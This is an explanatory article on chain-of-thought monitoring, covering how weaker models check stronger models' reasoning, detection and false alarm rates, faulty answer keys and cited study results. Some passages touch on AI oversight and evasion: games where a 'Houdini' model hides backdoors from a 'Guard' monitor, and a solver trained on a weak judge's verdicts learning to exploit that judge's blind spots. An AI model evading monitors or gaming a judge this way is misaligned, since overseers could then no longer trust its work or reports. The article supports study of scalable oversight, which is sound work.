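# Why Monitors Catch Fewer of Larger Models' Reasoning Errors, and When a Smaller Model Can Supervise a Larger One

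## What it means for one model to check another's reasoning

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most current models write out intermediate steps before answering a hard problem, and researchers call these steps a chain of thought. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a separate model, the monitor, reads the steps written by the first model, the solver, and flags what looks wrong. Developers often want the monitor to be smaller than the solver, because small models are cheap and in some respects easier to trust. In several studies, however, monitors catch a smaller share of wrong solutions as the solver becomes more capable.

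### What a monitor reads and what it returns

The chain of thought is part of how the solver reaches its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares it to working memory. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers, and a late result can get back to an early layer only through text the model has already written. A long enough calculation therefore has to go through the chain of thought. Earlier models wrote out their steps when prompted, whereas reasoning models are trained specifically to reason at length before answering. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) gives GPT-5 Thinking as an example of a reasoning model.

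Korbak and colleagues stress that a model's written reasoning leaves out some of its computation. This is a serious limit when inferring a model's motives from the text, but it matters less for finding errors, because a false step in a written argument is false regardless of what the network computed.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and monitors. They told the monitor to act as an impartial judge, showed it the problem and the solver's full response, and asked for an explanation followed by a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect". In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave monitors physics solutions in numbered steps and asked them to report whether there was an error, the number of the first false step, their confidence from 0 to 100, and a one-sentence reason.

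Yeadon and colleagues also ran versions in which the monitor saw the reference answer, which let it compare final answers without checking the reasoning. When the reference answer was marked as known to be correct, the average share of faulty solutions that monitors caught rose from 61.9% to 83.6%, but there was no sign of improvement on solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step. In ordinary use nobody has the reference answer, which is why they need the solver.

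Researchers also differ on what counts as wrong. Zhou and colleagues count a solution as wrong if its final answer is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues count it as wrong if any step is false. Of their 237 solutions, 83 had a wrong answer and another 24 had a right answer but an error in the steps leading to it. The final-answer rule is much easier to apply. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was correct but only 43% of the time on exactly which step went wrong first. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of expert-annotated solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and other fields. It scores monitors on whether their verdict is right and then on whether the flaw they name is the one the expert found, since a monitor can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason.

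### The detection rate and the false alarm rate

Suppose a solver produces 100 solutions, of which 30 are wrong, and a monitor flags 25 of the 100.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 18 (caught) | 12 (missed) | 30 |
| Correct solution | 7 (false alarms) | 63 (rightly accepted) | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong solutions that the monitor flags, here 18 out of 30, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct solutions that it flags, here 7 out of 70, or 10%. Each rate uses counts from only one row, so neither changes merely because the solver gets more problems right.

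A monitor that flags every solution has a detection rate and a false alarm rate of 100%, so its user still has to check all 100 solutions. A monitor that accepts every solution has a rate of 0% on both, but it is right about 70 of the 100, so accuracy alone makes it look better than it is. A monitor that flags half the solutions at random gets 50% on both. In all three cases the two rates are equal, so the verdicts give no information about which solutions contain errors. The monitor in the table is useful because its rates are 50 points apart.

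Some real monitors flag almost everything. Without a reference answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of the physics solutions. Its detection rate was 97.2%, the highest of the eight monitors that Yeadon and colleagues tested, but its false alarm rate was 92.2%. Anthropic's Fable 5 caught fewer errors, 72.6%, but raised false alarms on only 3.9% of the sound solutions, which made it by far the better monitor. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for step-by-step marking of advanced mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 erred the other way. It labelled the great majority of steps "Correct", so it rarely rejected good work but could not pick out the errors of stronger models.

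Even a skilled monitor can catch more errors at the expense of more false alarms. If it reports its confidence that a solution contains an error, its operator can lower the threshold for flagging a solution, which raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. A detection rate quoted without the false alarm rate may therefore reflect only where the operator set the threshold.

Balanced accuracy, one way to combine the rates, is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct solutions accepted. It is 0.75 for the table above, 0.5 for each of the three useless monitors, and 0.525 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which concerns monitors that judge whether a planted cue influenced an answer, multiplies the rates instead, so that always flagging and never flagging both score zero. Any single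 number hides which kind of mistake the monitor makes. In tests on deliberately corrupted solutions described in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, a scoring model named AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of the wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. That might suit someone for whom a missed error is a disaster, but it would be very expensive for someone who pays a person to review every flag.

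Papers in this field use "positive" in opposite senses, so a "false positive" can be a missed error in one paper and a false alarm in another. Zhou and colleagues count acceptance as the positive result, so their true negative rate is the detection rate, and one minus their true positive rate is the false alarm rate. Yeadon and colleagues count an error as the positive result and call the detection rate sensitivity.

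### Size, capability and the gap between two models

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training; a "7B" model has seven billion. People who talk about a small model checking a large one may mean the solver's size, the monitor's size, or the gap between them. Any two of these determine the third, so no experiment can change only one. If a 7B monitor catches fewer errors after its 7B solver is replaced with a 70B model, the cause might be that the larger model's errors are harder for any monitor to detect, or that the monitor is now smaller than the solver. Replacing the monitor with a 70B model as well helps separate these explanations. If detection recovers, the gap was the problem, but if it stays low, using a larger monitor does little to help.

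The size of the gap does not settle the matter either. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where the Guard's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) and D is the Houdini's rating minus the Guard's. At D = 400 the Guard wins one game in eleven. Over a middle range, they model skill in each role as a straight line against the model's general ability. Call the slopes g for the Guard and h for the Houdini. If the Guard has general ability x and the Houdini has x + d, then

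D = c + (h − g)x + hd,

where c is a constant that depends on the game. The same gap d gives the same odds at every level of ability only if the slopes are equal, and they usually were not. When the Houdini's task was to hide a backdoor in a program, its slope was the steeper one, which means that a fixed gap grows worse for the Guard as both models improve. (The reason was mostly that stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked at all.) In debate, where the Guard judges between two arguing models, the Guard's slope was steeper and the trend ran the other way. These games pit the monitor against an opponent that is trying to fool it; such deliberate concealment is a different and harder case than an honest mistake, and most of the evidence on reasoning errors concerns mistakes.

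Engels and colleagues measure the gap between a monitor and the model it checks by ability. Many discussions use parameter count instead, which can rank the two models differently. Zhou and colleagues define a model's capability as its pass rate, the share of problems it solves itself, estimated from 64 attempts at each problem. On one band of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B had a pass rate of about 0.6, while the older Qwen2.5-72B, with more than twice the parameters, had about 0.4. As a monitor on mathematics, the 72B model caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B. The second result is much less surprising when the models are compared by capability, because the 72B model is weaker than Qwen3-32B on hard problems despite being larger.

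Models of the same size can differ in capability, partly because training methods improve. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that better methods can pack skills such as reasoning and following instructions into fewer parameters, but that obscure facts, such as the founding year of a minor institution, still have to be stored. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no improvement over time in recall of such facts after controlling for size. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and criticized much of the paper, but found that this result survived every check they made. They also note that scores on benchmarks of general skill rose over the same period at fixed size, often dramatically. If Li is right, a small recent monitor might follow a solver's algebra and still miss a false statement about an unusual compound.

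Capability also doesn't depend only on a model's parameters, since a model usually does better when it can reason at length than when it answers at once. The parameter count itself may be unclear, because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text and so have a total size and a smaller active size. Developers of the leading closed models publish neither figure, and outside estimates are poor. Li's method put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, while Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion after correcting two problems with it. They think the spread suggests that the method is unreliable, and they do not defend their own figure. Someone choosing a monitor for a closed model can test what both models can solve, but cannot know which is larger.

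### Why anyone would use the weaker model as monitor

The usual reasons for using a smaller monitor are cost and speed. A monitor has to read everything it is responsible for checking, so using one as large as the solver means running a second large model on every problem. Checking often has to be quick, particularly when a system generates many candidate solutions and filters them, so Zhou and colleagues concentrated on models that do not reason at length.

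The other reason is that a weaker model is easier to trust. Korbak and colleagues point out that the more severe harms from AI typically require advanced capabilities, so there is less reason to worry that a weaker model is misleading its operators. Its makers are also more likely to have tested it thoroughly. Recchia and colleagues describe a family of methods in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" writes solutions and a limited but trusted "verifier" checks them. A monitor trusted to be honest may still not be capable enough to judge the reasoning it checks.

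Checking another model's reasoning is a case of a more general problem called scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues introduced the term in 2016 to mean using limited human supervision effectively, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave the term its now common meaning of supervising systems that may be better than the supervisor at most of the skills a task needs. It gives as an example a language model that has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal that is outdated or wrong. The question is whether a group of people with no medical training could get only sound advice from the model without ever asking a doctor.

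Checking an answer can be easier than producing it, which gives some reason for hope. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is quick. A derivation in physics has no such shortcut. Bowman and colleagues also found that people working with an unreliable chat assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points on two sets of difficult questions, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. The experiment was small, with results from four people on each set of 100 questions. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable-oversight protocols in production.

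### Checking a solution and training on the verdict

Much research on scalable oversight is about producing training signals, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, whereas the overseer of a finished system usually decides whether to accept one answer. A monitor that only checks answers doesn't change the solver, so each error it misses lets one bad solution through. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) instead uses a weaker judge's verdicts to reward a stronger model. The solver then learns to produce more of whatever the judge accepts, including any errors the judge misses.

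As a result, weaknesses that ordinary checking might never expose become important. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, wrongly accepted an average of 80.6% of replies that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. A solver that is trying to answer the question is unlikely to submit such a reply, but one that is rewarded for acceptance may well discover it. A detection rate measured on a fixed solver therefore can't be assumed to hold for one that is learning from the monitor. However, a faulty teacher doesn't always limit its student to its own level. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model.

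## How to measure detection across model sizes

The obvious way to find out whether a monitor misses more of a larger model's errors is to run several solvers on a benchmark, collect the solutions that the answer key marks wrong, and count how many of them the monitor flags. Unfortunately, the detection rate in that experiment can fall as solvers improve even when their errors have become no harder to spot. A more reliable experiment has seven steps:

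1. Choose problems with known answers, and check that the answers are right.
2. Sample several solutions to each problem from solvers of different sizes.
3. Label each solution's final answer as right or wrong and, separately, find its first false step.
4. Keep the problems that every solver sometimes gets wrong and sometimes gets right.
5. Take equal numbers of wrong solutions from each solver, plus correct solutions to the same problems.
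6. Give all of them to the same monitor, with the same prompt and the same threshold for flagging.
7. Report the detection rate and the false alarm rate for each solver, with margins of error.

### Choosing problems and sampling solutions

A suitable problem has a single answer that is easy to check and hard to guess, and few benchmark questions qualify. Yeadon and colleagues began with 228 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and ended up with 79. They removed questions that had images, were open to guessing or tested only recall. Some of the rest had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question on metal fatigue depended on a maximum number of loading cycles. Engineers use either 10⁶ or 10⁷, and the answer key assumed 10⁷, so a solver that chose 10⁶ would be marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound.

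The solvers should preferably be different sizes of one model family, released together. Otherwise, an apparent effect of size may come from a change in training methods between generations. Each solver needs to attempt each problem several times, since one attempt isn't enough to tell a problem it always fails from one it fails occasionally.

The monitor should also get the same kind of text from every solver. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested only open models because the developers of the main closed ones release only summaries of the reasoning. If a summary left out the false step, the monitor would appear to have missed it. Unfinished solutions cause a similar problem. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, and Claude Opus 5.5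 failed one of them only because it kept reaching its output limit. Such a response counts as a failure but may contain no false step for a monitor to find.

### Labelling solutions when the answer key may be wrong

In the physics study, physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, while two language models independently debated all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The physicists and the models agreed on the final answer 95.6% of the time and on whether the solution contained any error 79.3% of the time. When both named a first false step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time. Even an excellent monitor is therefore unlikely to score close to 100% on finding the exact step.

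Labels for final answers depend on the answer key, and a few wrong keys can distort measured detection surprisingly badly. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 problems, 20 of which have a wrong key. A weak solver truly solves 600 problems, including 12 of those 20, and a strong solver truly solves 950, including 19 of the 20. A monitor flags 68% of real errors and 5% of correct work for both solvers. Assume that neither solver's wrong answers match a wrong key.

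| | Weak solver | Strong solver |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 400 | 50 |
| Correct solutions that the key marks wrong | 12 | 19 |
| All solutions that the key marks wrong | 412 | 69 |
| Expected flags on real errors (68%) | 272 | 34 |
| Expected flags on the mismarked solutions (5%) | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Measured detection rate | 272.6 / 412 = 66% | 34.95 / 69 = 51% |

The monitor appears to be 15 points worse at checking the strong solver, although it catches real errors equally well in both cases. In general, if d is the true detection rate, f the false alarm rate, and m the share of "wrong" solutions that are in fact correct, then

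measured detection rate = d − m(d − f).

Here m is 3% for the weak solver and 28% for the strong one, because the number of real errors falls from 400 to 50 while the number of mismarked solutions barely changes. A still stronger solver that truly solved 990 problems, including all 20 with wrong keys, would have 10 real errors and 20 mismarked solutions, and the measured rate would be 26%. The false alarm rate stays at 5% throughout, so reporting it would not reveal the distortion. Even two wrong keys in the 1,000 would lower the strong solver's measured rate by more than two percentage points.

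The physicists who contributed TheoPhysEval's problems also supplied the answers, and at first OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. Chandra and colleagues consulted the contributors and found subtle mistakes in the contributors' solutions. After the corrections, Astra was right in every one of those cases and had one wrong answer out of 50. If a monitor test had used the original marks, most of Astra's "errors" would have been correct work. The same mistakes would have mattered far less for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which still had 23 wrong answers after the corrections.

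Faulty answer keys are common in physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. They blamed the question or its reference answer in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in 8. Those proportions would not hold for errors in general, because faulty keys are concentrated among the questions that a grader always marks wrong for a strong model. The grader can also be at fault when the key is right. On another benchmark, a rule-based grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key expressed the same quantity as √6P/18.

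The problem extends beyond physics. In image classification, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compares 103 models and finds that 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate are on images with suspect labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that many wrong labels in newer benchmarks were copied from older ones. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier research in which label errors led evaluators to pick the weaker model.

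The remedy is to have an expert rework every problem on which the strongest solver disagrees with the key, correct the key where necessary, and regrade all the solvers. The expert also needs to rework the problems for a sample of the accepted solutions, because a wrong answer that matches a wrong key is marked correct. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 reference answers and judged 16 to be incorrect or physically defective. They used corrected answers for 14 of the 79 questions they kept.

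### Matching the problems and collecting enough errors

Strong solvers fail mostly on hard problems, whereas weak solvers fail on easy ones too. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of errors on easy problems and 50% on hard ones, regardless of which solver made them. A weak solver makes 300 errors of each kind, so the monitor catches 65% of them. A strong solver makes 10 errors on easy problems and 190 on hard ones, so the monitor catches 51.5%. The rate falls even though the two solvers' errors on any given problem are equally easy to catch. The difference disappears if the comparison uses only problems that both solvers sometimes get wrong and, for each problem, includes the same number of errors from each solver.

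The practical importance of this is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues found that the detection rate depended on solver strength but had no predictable relation to problem difficulty. They also found that monitors were less likely to recognise correct solutions to harder problems, so a test with unmatched problems can still give the wrong false alarm rate. The correct solutions should therefore come from the same problems as the errors.

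Matching tends to select problems with wrong answer keys, because these make up a disproportionate share of the problems a strong solver appears to get wrong. In the worked example, 2% of all problems have wrong keys, compared with 20 of the 69 that the strong solver appears to fail. Keeping only problems that every solver is marked right on at least once removes most of these, since a solver that always reaches the true answer never matches a wrong key. However, the test then covers only problems of medium difficulty for all the solvers. Anyone who plans to use the monitor on harder work should also report the rates for the unmatched problems, with carefully checked labels.

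The other difficulty is that good solvers make few errors. GPT-6 Astra got only one answer wrong in TheoPhysEval, so a monitor's detection rate on its errors could only be 0% or 100%. If the true rate is about 60%, the 95% margin of error is roughly 19 points either way with 25 errors and 10 points with 100. Comparing two solvers takes more errors because both detection rates are uncertain. With 100 errors from each solver, the margin on the difference is about 14 points. A study needs about 375 errors from each solver to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 10-point difference. A solver that is right 95% of the time would have to write about 7,500 solutions to make 375 errors.

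These figures hold only if the errors are independent, and errors on the same problem usually aren't. If a solver makes the same slip in ten attempts at one problem, the tester learns little more from the ten than from one. The physics study allowed for this by resampling whole questions. It drew 79 questions at random from its set of 79, with repeats allowed, took every solution to each question drawn, and recalculated the result. It repeated this 2,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 95% of results. Taking equal numbers of errors from each solver keeps the margins comparable and stops the weakest solver from dominating any pooled figure, but it doesn't correct for repeated errors.

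### Keeping the monitor the same

A monitor hosted by its developer can be updated without notice during a study. Yeadon and colleagues gathered verdicts in several stages, partly from hosted models, and acknowledge that such updates could have affected comparisons between stages. If a tester checks the small solvers one month and the large ones the next, an update to the monitor could look like an effect of solver size. The tester can avoid this by sending all the solutions to the monitor in a single random order.

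The monitor should also not be one of the solvers. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower at finding errors in its own reasoning than in other models'. If R1 were one of the solvers, a monitor based on R1 would show a dip in detection for that solver that was unrelated to its size.

Monitors that return a score need a threshold, and one that works on one set of solutions may not work on another. Process reward models, which score each part of a solution, posed this problem for He and colleagues. They doubted that thresholds chosen on existing datasets would suit their much longer reasoning, so they flagged any part that scored more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset. If the scores follow a bell curve, that rule flags about 16% of the parts no matter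 how many contain errors. Recalculating the threshold for each solver would therefore flag about as much of a nearly perfect solver's work as of a poor one's. It is better to choose the threshold on a separate set of solutions and keep it fixed.

Even a fixed threshold can affect solvers differently. Suppose the detection rate falls from 70% for a small solver to 60% for a large one, while the false alarm rate falls from 15% to 5%. The monitor is more lenient with the large solver, perhaps because that solver writes more confidently, but the gap between the two rates is 55 points for both solvers. The AUC is a useful check because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, and chance is 0.5. In the physics study, Fable 5 scored 0.901, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, which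 flagged nearly everything, scored 0.473.

Solution length also affects monitors that judge one step at a time. If such a monitor wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, and rejects any solution with at least one flag, it will reject 22% of correct 12-step solutions and 55% of correct 40-step ones. A solver that writes more steps will therefore seem to produce more false alarms. When Yeadon and colleagues ran their monitors this way, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged at least one step in about 82% of the sound solutions. Average balanced accuracy across the eight monitors was 0.614, slightly lower than the 0.637 they averaged when reading whole solutions.

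Many papers report precision, the share of flagged solutions that are wrong, or F1, which combines precision with the detection rate. Both depend on how often the solver errs. With a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, precision is 80% for a solver that is wrong 40% of the time and 24% for one that is wrong 5% of the time. F1 would also fall as solvers improved, even if the monitor's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, so it is a poor measure for comparing a monitor's performance across solvers.

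### Natural errors and injected errors

Because natural errors are scarce and hard to label, researchers often inject errors into correct solutions. Roytburg and colleagues used both kinds. For the injected errors, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert one plausible mistake into a correct solution and carry it through to a wrong final answer. They wanted the edited solutions to stay within 15% of the original length and avoid giveaway words such as "incorrect". For the natural errors, they collected wrong solutions to problems that most of their solvers had failed. Three small monitors judged each solution with a one-word yes or no. The table gives their balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from law school admission tests (LSAT).

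| Monitor | Kind of error | MATH | GPQA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | Injected | 0.865 | 0.569 | 0.646 |
| | Natural | 0.793 | 0.542 | 0.830 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Injected | 0.852 | 0.544 | 0.651 |
| | Natural | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Injected | 0.400 | 0.522 | 0.559 |
| | Natural | 0.501 | 0.520 | 0.580 |

On MATH, Phi-3-Mini and OLMo-3-7B did better on injected errors, but on LSAT they did much better on natural ones, so no fixed adjustment would convert a result for injected errors into one for natural errors. The LSAT result may also partly reflect how the researchers selected problems. Phi-3-Mini caught 94% of DeepSeek-R1's natural errors on LSAT but only 7% of Gemma-3-12B's, and the three solvers with the lowest detection rates were the three that generally wrote the shortest reasoning. If hard problems lead most solvers to write at length, a monitor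 could do well by flagging long solutions without following the logic. Injection can also change a solution's length. Only 68% of the edited MATH solutions were within the 15% length limit, and the edited versions of Gemma-3-12B's solutions were typically 23% longer than the originals.

Detection rates for individual solvers are more useful than averages for comparing model sizes. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini caught between 70% and 88% of injected errors across eleven solvers, but between 35% and 85% of natural ones. The 35% was for GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate solver in the study, even though Phi-3-Mini caught 77% of the errors injected into that model's solutions. For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, it caught 78% of injected errors and 84% of natural ones. The two solvers therefore seem about equally easy to check if only injected errors are measured.

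This is not surprising, since Gemini wrote all the injected errors. Changing the solver changed only the text around them, whereas a natural error is one the solver made and failed to catch. Solver capability does not explain the whole pattern, however. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were the most accurate solvers after the two GPT-OSS models, yet Phi-3-Mini caught 73% and 81% of their natural errors, respectively. How fully a solver writes out its steps also seems to matter.

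Injected errors are still useful for testing whether a monitor works at all, or whether a new prompt improves it. They are easy to produce, their location is known, and the same problems can be used for every solver. But any claim that larger solvers' errors are harder to catch has to be based on natural errors.

### Right answers reached through faulty reasoning

Some solutions reach the right answer despite a false step. If a test labels only final answers, a monitor that flags one of these solutions is counted as raising a false alarm. In the physics study, 24 of the 154 solutions with right answers contained a false step, so final-answer labels would have given a perfect monitor of reasoning a false alarm rate of 16%. As solvers become more accurate, these cases can make up a larger share of the remaining errors. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026)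 reports that the best of 39 models exceeded 95% accuracy on 75 problems in quantum field theory, but that models sometimes reached correct answers their reasoning did not support.

Most of the 24 errors were fairly harmless. Yeadon and colleagues found that eight occurred in exploratory work or were corrected later, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the conclusion. The main argument failed in only two solutions. One of these addressed whether a mute on a violin's bridge would raise or lower a certain resonance frequency. The solver correctly answered that the frequency would fall, but gave as its reason that the amplitude decreases, and amplitude is a different quantity.

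Without a reference answer, the monitors caught about half of these 24 errors on average. Recchia and colleagues found a similar weakness in arguments about whether computer programs were correct. The best model identified the flaw in 77% of arguments whose verdict on the program was wrong, but in only 40% of those whose verdict was right for the wrong reason. Human experts did worse on both, at 60% and 26%, so some of the difficulty may be in agreeing on what the flaw is.

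### Why the monitor should not see the reference answer

A monitor given the tester's reference answers could score well without checking the reasoning. In the physics study, a rule that flagged every solution whose final answer differed from the reference would have caught 83 of the 107 faulty solutions with no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would have been 0.888, compared with 0.844 for Fable 5, the best monitor, which read the reasoning without the reference.

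The monitors behaved rather like that rule. Giving them the reference answer, marked as known to be correct, raised their average detection rate by 30 points on solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the rate fell by 8 points (95% interval −20 to +3). The reference answer also made large differences in skill hard to see. With it, Qwen3-32B caught 96% of the solutions with wrong answers and Fable 5 caught 99%. Without it, Qwen3-32B's overall balanced accuracy was 0.528, hardly better than guessing.

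To test the effect directly, Yeadon and colleagues kept the solutions unchanged and gave seven of the monitors false reference answers. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they presented the solution's own answer as the correct one. The monitors flagged a share of these solutions that was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact false step without a reference. The monitor accepted the solution in only 2 of those cases when given the true reference, but in 98 when given the matching false one. Stronger monitors were just as vulnerable. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions without a reference and 19% with the matching false one.

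In the reverse test, the researchers paired 50 sound solutions with a wrong reference answer. The share that the monitor flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor marked a specific reasoning step as wrong, even though the reasoning had no known error. Such explanations can look like careful checking when the monitor is reacting to a mismatch between the solution's answer and the reference answer.

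Showing the monitor the reference answer also reverses the effect of a bad answer key. In the worked example, wrong keys lowered the strong solver's measured detection rate because the monitor accepted correct work that the key had marked wrong. A monitor that could see the wrong key would tend to flag that work, and the tester would count each flag as a caught error, so the measured rate could be too high.

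### What DeltaBench and FindTheFlaws offer

Two public datasets can save a tester much of the labelling. DeltaBench (He et al.) contains 1,236 long pieces of reasoning by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The pieces cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, and average about 4,400 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers divided each piece into sections, 16 on average, and had people with graduate training mark which sections contained errors, where each error began, and how to correct it. To balance difficulty, they had first asked six other models to attempt the problems, then sampled problems evenly across levels of success.

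The errors occurred naturally, and the detailed labels help explain why a monitor does badly. Monitors that read the whole text did worse on reasoning of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on reasoning of 1,000 to 3,000. Most were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting a mistaken strategy. If a monitor misses more of a larger solver's errors, testers can use labels like these to check whether the larger solver writes more or makes different kinds of mistakes. The best monitor at the time, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, and only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Those scores are old, but the labelled reasoning is still useful for testing newer monitors.

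FindTheFlaws covers more fields. After experts removed ambiguous items, Recchia and colleagues had 222 solutions to medical questions, 382 in science, 190 in mathematics, and 1,266 items on programming. Experts also labelled each of the roughly 4,000 sentences in another 372 solutions, which cover law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The medical errors are all natural, but experts wrote the flawed science solutions, so pooling the two would mix natural and deliberate errors. The researchers used a Claude model to judge whether a monitor had named the same flaw as the expert, and they warn that it may favour certain styles of explanation.

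Neither dataset can replace new data for comparing solvers of different sizes. DeltaBench has only three solvers, each from a different developer, and automatic checks selected reasoning that was likely to contain errors, so it has fewer sound solutions than ordinary use would produce. The flaws in FindTheFlaws come from leading models and human experts, not from a series of solvers of increasing size. Before paying experts to label new solutions, researchers can use both datasets to compare prompts, set a threshold, and find out which kinds of error a monitor tends to miss. Because both are public, a recent monitor may have seen them in training, so a good score on either needs confirming on new problems.

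## What the measurements show

Before reasoning models existed, researchers had already found that stronger models' flaws were harder to point out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to summarize texts and criticize the summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Later studies tested solutions to problems in mathematics, science and logic, and most found the same tendency. It has exceptions, and it depends more clearly on the solver's capability than on its size.

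### Flaws in summaries

In the 2022 experiment, a person asked about one aspect of a short story, encyclopedia entry or web article, and a model answered in up to a paragraph. A critic model then had to name a flaw in the answer. For example, one answer placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. People judged whether each critique was valid and helpful.

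Saunders and colleagues used five models of varying capability. Parameter counts were a poor way to compare them, partly because the models had been pretrained on different text, so the researchers ranked them by their loss after fine-tuning, which was further training on examples people had written for these tasks. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token gives the token that actually comes next a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average. A "larger" model in this study is therefore a more capable one, in the sense that it better predicts what people write when they summarize and criticize. Among the models that were directly comparable, those with more parameters generally had lower losses.

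People found no flaw in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' answers and in more than 30% of the best models' answers. The better models may have made fewer mistakes, or people may have missed more of their mistakes. A separate test on longer texts gives some evidence that people missed a lot. They found flaws in 54% of the best model's answers when working alone and in 78% when they could consult model-written critiques.

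Saunders and colleagues therefore also examined just the answers in which people had found a flaw. Critic models still produced helpful critiques less often when a larger model had written the answer. This comparison leaves out flaws that people missed, so it may understate the difference.

Each model learned to answer and to criticize from the same training, so when it checked its own answers, the critic was exactly as capable as the author. Larger models criticized their own answers more successfully than smaller models did, because their greater skill as critics more than made up for their answers being harder to criticize. If the solver improves while the monitor stays small, the answers get harder to criticize and the monitor gets no better at criticizing them.

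The improvement in self-criticism may not be general. The trend was less clear on four artificial tasks, including adding six-digit numbers and alphabetizing words, and Saunders and colleagues wrote that they had no strong reason to think it was fundamental. They also did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Developers now use this method to train reasoning models.

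The results also can't be read directly as detection rates for reasoning errors, because most of the critiques concerned something the summary had left out, not a false step in an argument. The critics had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, so this test doesn't measure a false alarm rate.

### Fifteen models checking one another

Zhou and colleagues measured both rates on reasoning problems. They used each of 15 models as both solver and monitor, which gave 225 pairings. Fourteen of the models were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 that tested knowledge of academic subjects, and 901 that required reasoning in ordinary language.

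Each solver attempted each problem 64 times, which produced more than four million solutions. For the math problems, the researchers used other programs and two language models to recheck final answers that did not seem to match the answer key. From each set of 64, they picked eight solutions for the monitors to read, four right and four wrong where possible.

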